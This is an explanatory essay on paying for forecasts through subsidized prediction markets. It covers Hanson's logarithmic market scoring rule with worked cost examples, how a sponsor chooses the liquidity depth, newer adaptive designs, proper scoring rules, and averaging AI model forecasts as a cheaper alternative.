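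## Paying for information directly

An agent that reads Ethiopian election results in Amharic profits from traders who sell to it too cheaply. A coffee importer or a foreign ministry might gladly pay for the same research. If one of them agrees to cover the market maker's losses, the agent can profit even if no other bettor trades at a bad price.

### A market maker with a fixed budget

In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson describes a case where an order book fails because one person knows something about a question and everyone else knows that they don't. Nobody will trade with that person, so the price never reflects the knowledge. Hanson's solution is the market scoring rule, a market maker that uses a formula to always quote a price and trades with anyone, while a sponsor pays for its losses.

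The logarithmic version is the best known, and it is the formula that AI agents traded against in Galanis' experiments. For a yes/no question, let q1 be the number of "yes" contracts the formula has sold and q2 the number of "no" contracts. A cost function keeps track of how much traders have paid:

- cost function: C = b × ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))
- price of "yes": e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

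A trader pays whatever the purchase adds to C. The sponsor chooses b, which sets how many contracts it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is $1,000 and the question is whether the central bank will cut rates. Before anyone trades, the price is 50 cents and C is $693. An agent that puts the chance at 80% buys until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes 1,386 contracts. That raises C to $1,609, so the agent pays the difference of $916, or about 66 cents a contract. If the bank cuts, the contracts pay $1,386 and the agent earns $470. If it doesn't, the agent loses $916. If the true chance is 80%, the agent makes $193 on average.

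The agent has no reason to stop buying before the price reaches 80 cents or to continue afterward, because it estimates that each contract is worth 80 cents. The price therefore matches its estimate.

A trader who moves the probability of the actual outcome from one value to another earns b × ln(new/old), so moving the price from 50 cents to 80 earns 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.5), or $470. If a second agent then raises the price from 80 cents to 95 and the bank cuts, that agent earns $172. The sponsor owes $642 in total, the same as if one agent had moved the price from 50 cents to 95 alone. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the cost always depends only on the first and last prices, because each trader in effect pays off the one before.

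A price can't rise above a dollar, so the sponsor of a two-outcome question that opens at 50 cents can lose at most b × ln 2, which is $693 here. If traders push the price the wrong way, the sponsor makes money.

### Why informed agents become welcome

An ordinary maker's losses grow as informed takers arrive. Makers lost $85,407 during the Netflix interview because so many takers knew which words counted. A formula-based maker with b set at $1,000 and an opening price of 50 cents would have lost at most $693, however many agents were listening. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, point out that the maker's loss to informed traders is also the subsidy that pays them to correct the price. The sponsor can therefore treat adverse selection as a budgeted expense.

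The sponsor's money also gets around the no-trade theorem. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, explain that the subsidy makes trading positive-sum for traders, so even perfectly rational traders should take part. Ann and Ben refused to bet because each feared what the other knew, but either can trade against the sponsor's formula without that fear because it has no private information.

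But if a hundred agents read the same court ruling, the first to trade takes nearly all of the subsidy, however much work the others did, and agents are again competing on speed. The sponsor may then be paying for news that everyone would have had a minute later.

Moallemi and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, changing the formula's depth over time. If a contract depends on a running score, such as that of a football match, a formula they designed for such contracts would, at a fixed depth, lose on average half its budget in the last quarter of the match, when the result is becoming obvious to anyone watching. A sponsor who wants early warning can start with a deep market and make it shallower on a set schedule, so that more of the money goes to early traders.

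Agents may also have reason to mislead. Chen and Pennock note that a trader who trades only once does best by moving the price to its honest estimate, but one who can trade again may bluff and then profit from correcting the other traders' errors.

### What the sponsor has to decide

Somebody has to choose each question, write its rules, pay for it and pick b. Chen and Pennock call setting b "more art than science". The table shows the effect of b on a question that opens at 50 cents. The last two columns give an agent's average profit, before research costs, if its research changes the estimate a lot or a little.

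| b | Most the sponsor can lose | Contracts that move the price from 50 to 80 cents | Profit if research leads to 80% or 20% | Profit if research leads to 60% or 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.93 | 14 | $1.93 | $0.20 |
| $100 | $69 | 139 | $19 | $2 |
| $1,000 | $693 | 1,386 | $193 | $20 |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | 13,863 | $1,927 | $201 |

FutureSearch's forecaster spent $8 on one question. At that cost, research that moves the estimate to 80% is worth doing only if b is at least about $42, and research that moves it to 60% needs a b of almost $400. A small b also lets almost anyone manipulate the price. If the true chance is 50%, moving the price to 80 cents costs a manipulator $223 on average when b is $1,000 but only $2.23 when b is $10. A market that small would also be useless to a hedger who wants a thousand contracts.

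The sponsor's loss also depends on the opening price. Hanson advises sponsors to open at their own best estimate, so that they pay only for what they didn't already know. If the sponsor thinks an event is 10% likely, opening there with b at $1,000 limits the average loss to $325. The loss could reach $2,303 if the event happens and traders saw it coming.

A single logarithmic market can cover several questions together. Three yes/no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and with b at $1,000, a market over all eight can lose at most $2,079, the same as three separate markets. Traders can then also place conditional bets, such as on a rate cut if inflation falls. With many questions, however, updating the prices can become computationally impractical.

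IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has sponsored markets of this kind. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, which ran from 2011 to 2013 with about 100 questions on foreign events open at a time, and the plans for SciCast, a larger successor on science and technology. DAGGRE paid its users, but not for accuracy, and SciCast was not going to pay its users at all, so neither project can show how much research a cash subsidy would buy.

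### Ten-dollar markets

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks AI changes this calculation. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes the essay in which he proposed "info finance", which means starting from a fact you want to know and then designing a market to draw it out. Buterin argues that with AI, even markets with $10 of volume, far too small to repay a person's research, could give reasonably good answers and would need only a small subsidy, if any.

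The top row of the table roughly matches the market he has in mind, since moving its price from 50 to 80 cents takes a bet of $9.16. An agent would earn $1.93 on average, which is far less than the cost of an $8 forecast but easily covers one that costs a few cents. Sponsoring all of Kalshi's million or so standalone markets this way would cost at most $6.9 million.

Subsidies can cover the cost of research if that cost is low enough, but it is less clear who would pay them. Buterin describes the forecasts as a public good, and anyone can read a public price without contributing to it. Asterisk found little sign of buyers in existing markets. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted Kalshi's COVID-19 prices, and Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for over ten years with minimal effect on institutions. Small subsidies make answers cheaper to supply but do not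 create demand for them.

Private questions avoid the free-rider problem. A company that wants to know whether a supplier will deliver on time can run a market among agents and keep the price to itself.

Buterin has since looked for another source of money. According to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026), he warned in February that the exchanges rely too heavily on uninformed gamblers. He proposed contracts on regional prices of goods and services. A personal AI model would choose a mix of these contracts to offset its owner's future living costs. Hedgers would then cover the informed traders' winnings in return for insurance. Buterin concedes that it is an obstacle that most large prediction markets pay no interest on the money traders tie up.

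### Newer versions of the formula

Polymarket switched from an automated market maker to an order book. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) attributes the switch to tighter spreads, support for limit orders and not having to subsidize each market. Aldridge concludes more generally that an automated market maker is worth its cost while counterparties are scarce, but not once enough traders quote their own prices.

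Sponsors would find the formula easier to use if they didn't have to guess b in advance. Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, blend several formulas, some deep and some shallow, and adjust the mix after each trade. The mix shifts towards the deep formulas when trades are moving the price a lot, and towards the shallow ones when the sponsor's possible loss is growing. A small fee covers each adjustment so that traders can't profit from it. The sponsor's loss is capped at about the most the deepest formula could lose, plus an allowance for the mixing.

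Nueve and colleagues have tested this only in simulations. One-sided buying makes the formula shallower, but it also happens when well-informed agents agree that the price is wrong. In that case, the sponsor would save money but learn the answer more slowly.

A formula could also run next to an order book. *Who Aggregates Information?* models this with makers who post offers on the book before news arrives and can't cancel them. Suppose the news will move a 50-cent contract to either 60 or 40. The makers offer to buy only at 40 or less and sell only at 60 or more, so informed traders can't profit from them. Informed traders go to the formula instead and move its price to 60 or 40. With b at $1,000, this costs the sponsor about $20 on average.

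Bettors who overpay then arrive. Most of what they lose goes to the makers on the book, but some buy from the formula. If they push its price from 60 to 63 cents while the true value is still 60, the sponsor recovers about $2. The formula supplies the accurate price, and the makers depend on the overpayment. But a deep enough formula would draw all the bettors away from the book. The study's trading data contain no formula, so this arrangement remains a prediction.

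The study has firmer evidence on questions with many possible answers. Exchanges usually run a separate order book for each answer. Buying "yes" on every answer returns exactly $1, but across 16,036 Polymarket events, the cost of doing so rose with the number of answers and was about 10 cents higher with ten answers than with two. Almost all of the increase came from makers' markups. A single formula for all the answers always quotes prices that add up to $1, before fees.

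Sponsors may want reasons as well as a probability. *Evidence Markets* (2026) modifies Hanson's formula so that traders submit evidence along with their probabilities, and it scores the quality of all the evidence collected so far.

How a sponsor pays for evidence can affect how many contracts are settled wrongly. Chen and colleagues simulated a sponsor with a fixed budget and up to 60 contracts on whether datasets would be released on time. When the sponsor paid an agent for each report, the agent repeatedly filed the same findings, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation. Paying only for new evidence avoided this.

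### Doing without the market

A sponsor can also pay a forecaster directly. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose the sponsor pays $10 × (1 − error²), where the error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes a rate cut is 70% likely earns $7.90 on average by saying so, $7.50 by saying 90% and $7.00 by saying 100%.

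Many natural-looking payment formulas can pay more for a dishonest forecast than an honest one. If the sponsor paid $10 times the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect to earn $5.80 for reporting 70% and $7.00 for claiming certainty.

Even a proper scoring rule can waste money. The first formula pays $7.50 to anybody who says 50% without doing any research. An agent whose research moves its forecast to 80% earns $8.40 on average, so the research adds only 90 cents. The sponsor could subtract what a free forecast would have earned and pay only for the improvement. A market scoring rule does this automatically, using the last price as the free forecast. It also avoids paying ten times for the same forecast from ten copies of one agent.

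A sponsor can often do without a payment formula by querying several models itself and averaging their answers. Chen and colleagues cite a three-month tournament in which the combined forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. Simple averages seem to work well despite a theoretical problem with combining forecasts. Hanson lists three reasonable requirements for a method, one being that updating on news should give the same result before or after combining, and any method that meets two of them must adopt a single forecaster's view. A bigger limitation is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may provide less information than two independent forecasters.

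This makes markets look like needless overhead. The agent in the rate-cut example earned $193 on average, but it had to put up $916 and wait for the bank's decision. Somebody had to write the contract and judge the outcome, and the sponsor risked $693. Asking several models for estimates would have cost a few dollars, and AI systems already forecast about as well as the best human forecasters.

The head of FutureSearch argues more broadly in Asterisk that a chatbot can explain its forecast, answer follow-up questions, help its user decide what to do, and discuss subjects that nobody could turn into a contract. The article adds that a chatbot avoids insider trading and disputes over settlement. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, so its head has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't rest on the firm's own products.

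### What a market can still add

Models can't provide information that nobody has given them. A shop manager who sees goods piling up in the stockroom has no reason to tell a stranger's chatbot, but a market pays the manager for that information even if the sponsor doesn't know the manager exists. Chen and colleagues conclude that the case for a market is strongest when information is costly, scattered and held by people who will reveal it only if it benefits them, and weakest when cooperative forecasters will answer cheaply. Their simulation did not compare a market with a simple average of forecasts, the comparison a sponsor would most like to see.

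A market also lets people overrule a model. If millions of people ask the same chatbot, its provider's errors and biases reach all of them, and someone who knows better can't change the answer. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) that decisions can get worse overall when everybody adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate one for each of them. In a market, one well-funded dissenter can move the price. This protection fails if every trader's agent runs on the same model and nobody bothers to disagree.

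The third reply is that prices leave a public record that anyone can compare with what happened. That is a good reason to publish forecasts but a weaker reason to trade on them, since Metaculus keeps such a record without a market. Asterisk makes the stronger argument that large sums of money attract press coverage, so officials and executives see the same number and know that others have seen it. Neither a private chat nor a ten-dollar market would achieve this.

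Sponsors can combine the two methods. Suppose the manager knows that a contract on the company's sales is worth 70 cents, and the public record alone suggests 65. If the sponsor opens a market at 50 cents with b at $1,000, agents that read the public record earn about $77 on average and the manager earns $6. If the sponsor queries the models first and opens at 65 cents, those agents have nothing to gain by trading. With b raised to $10,000, the manager earns about $56, which is less than the sponsor would have paid all traders in the first market. The sponsor's maximum loss rises from $693 to about $10,500, but it would lose that much only if traders moved the price all the way to the correct outcome.
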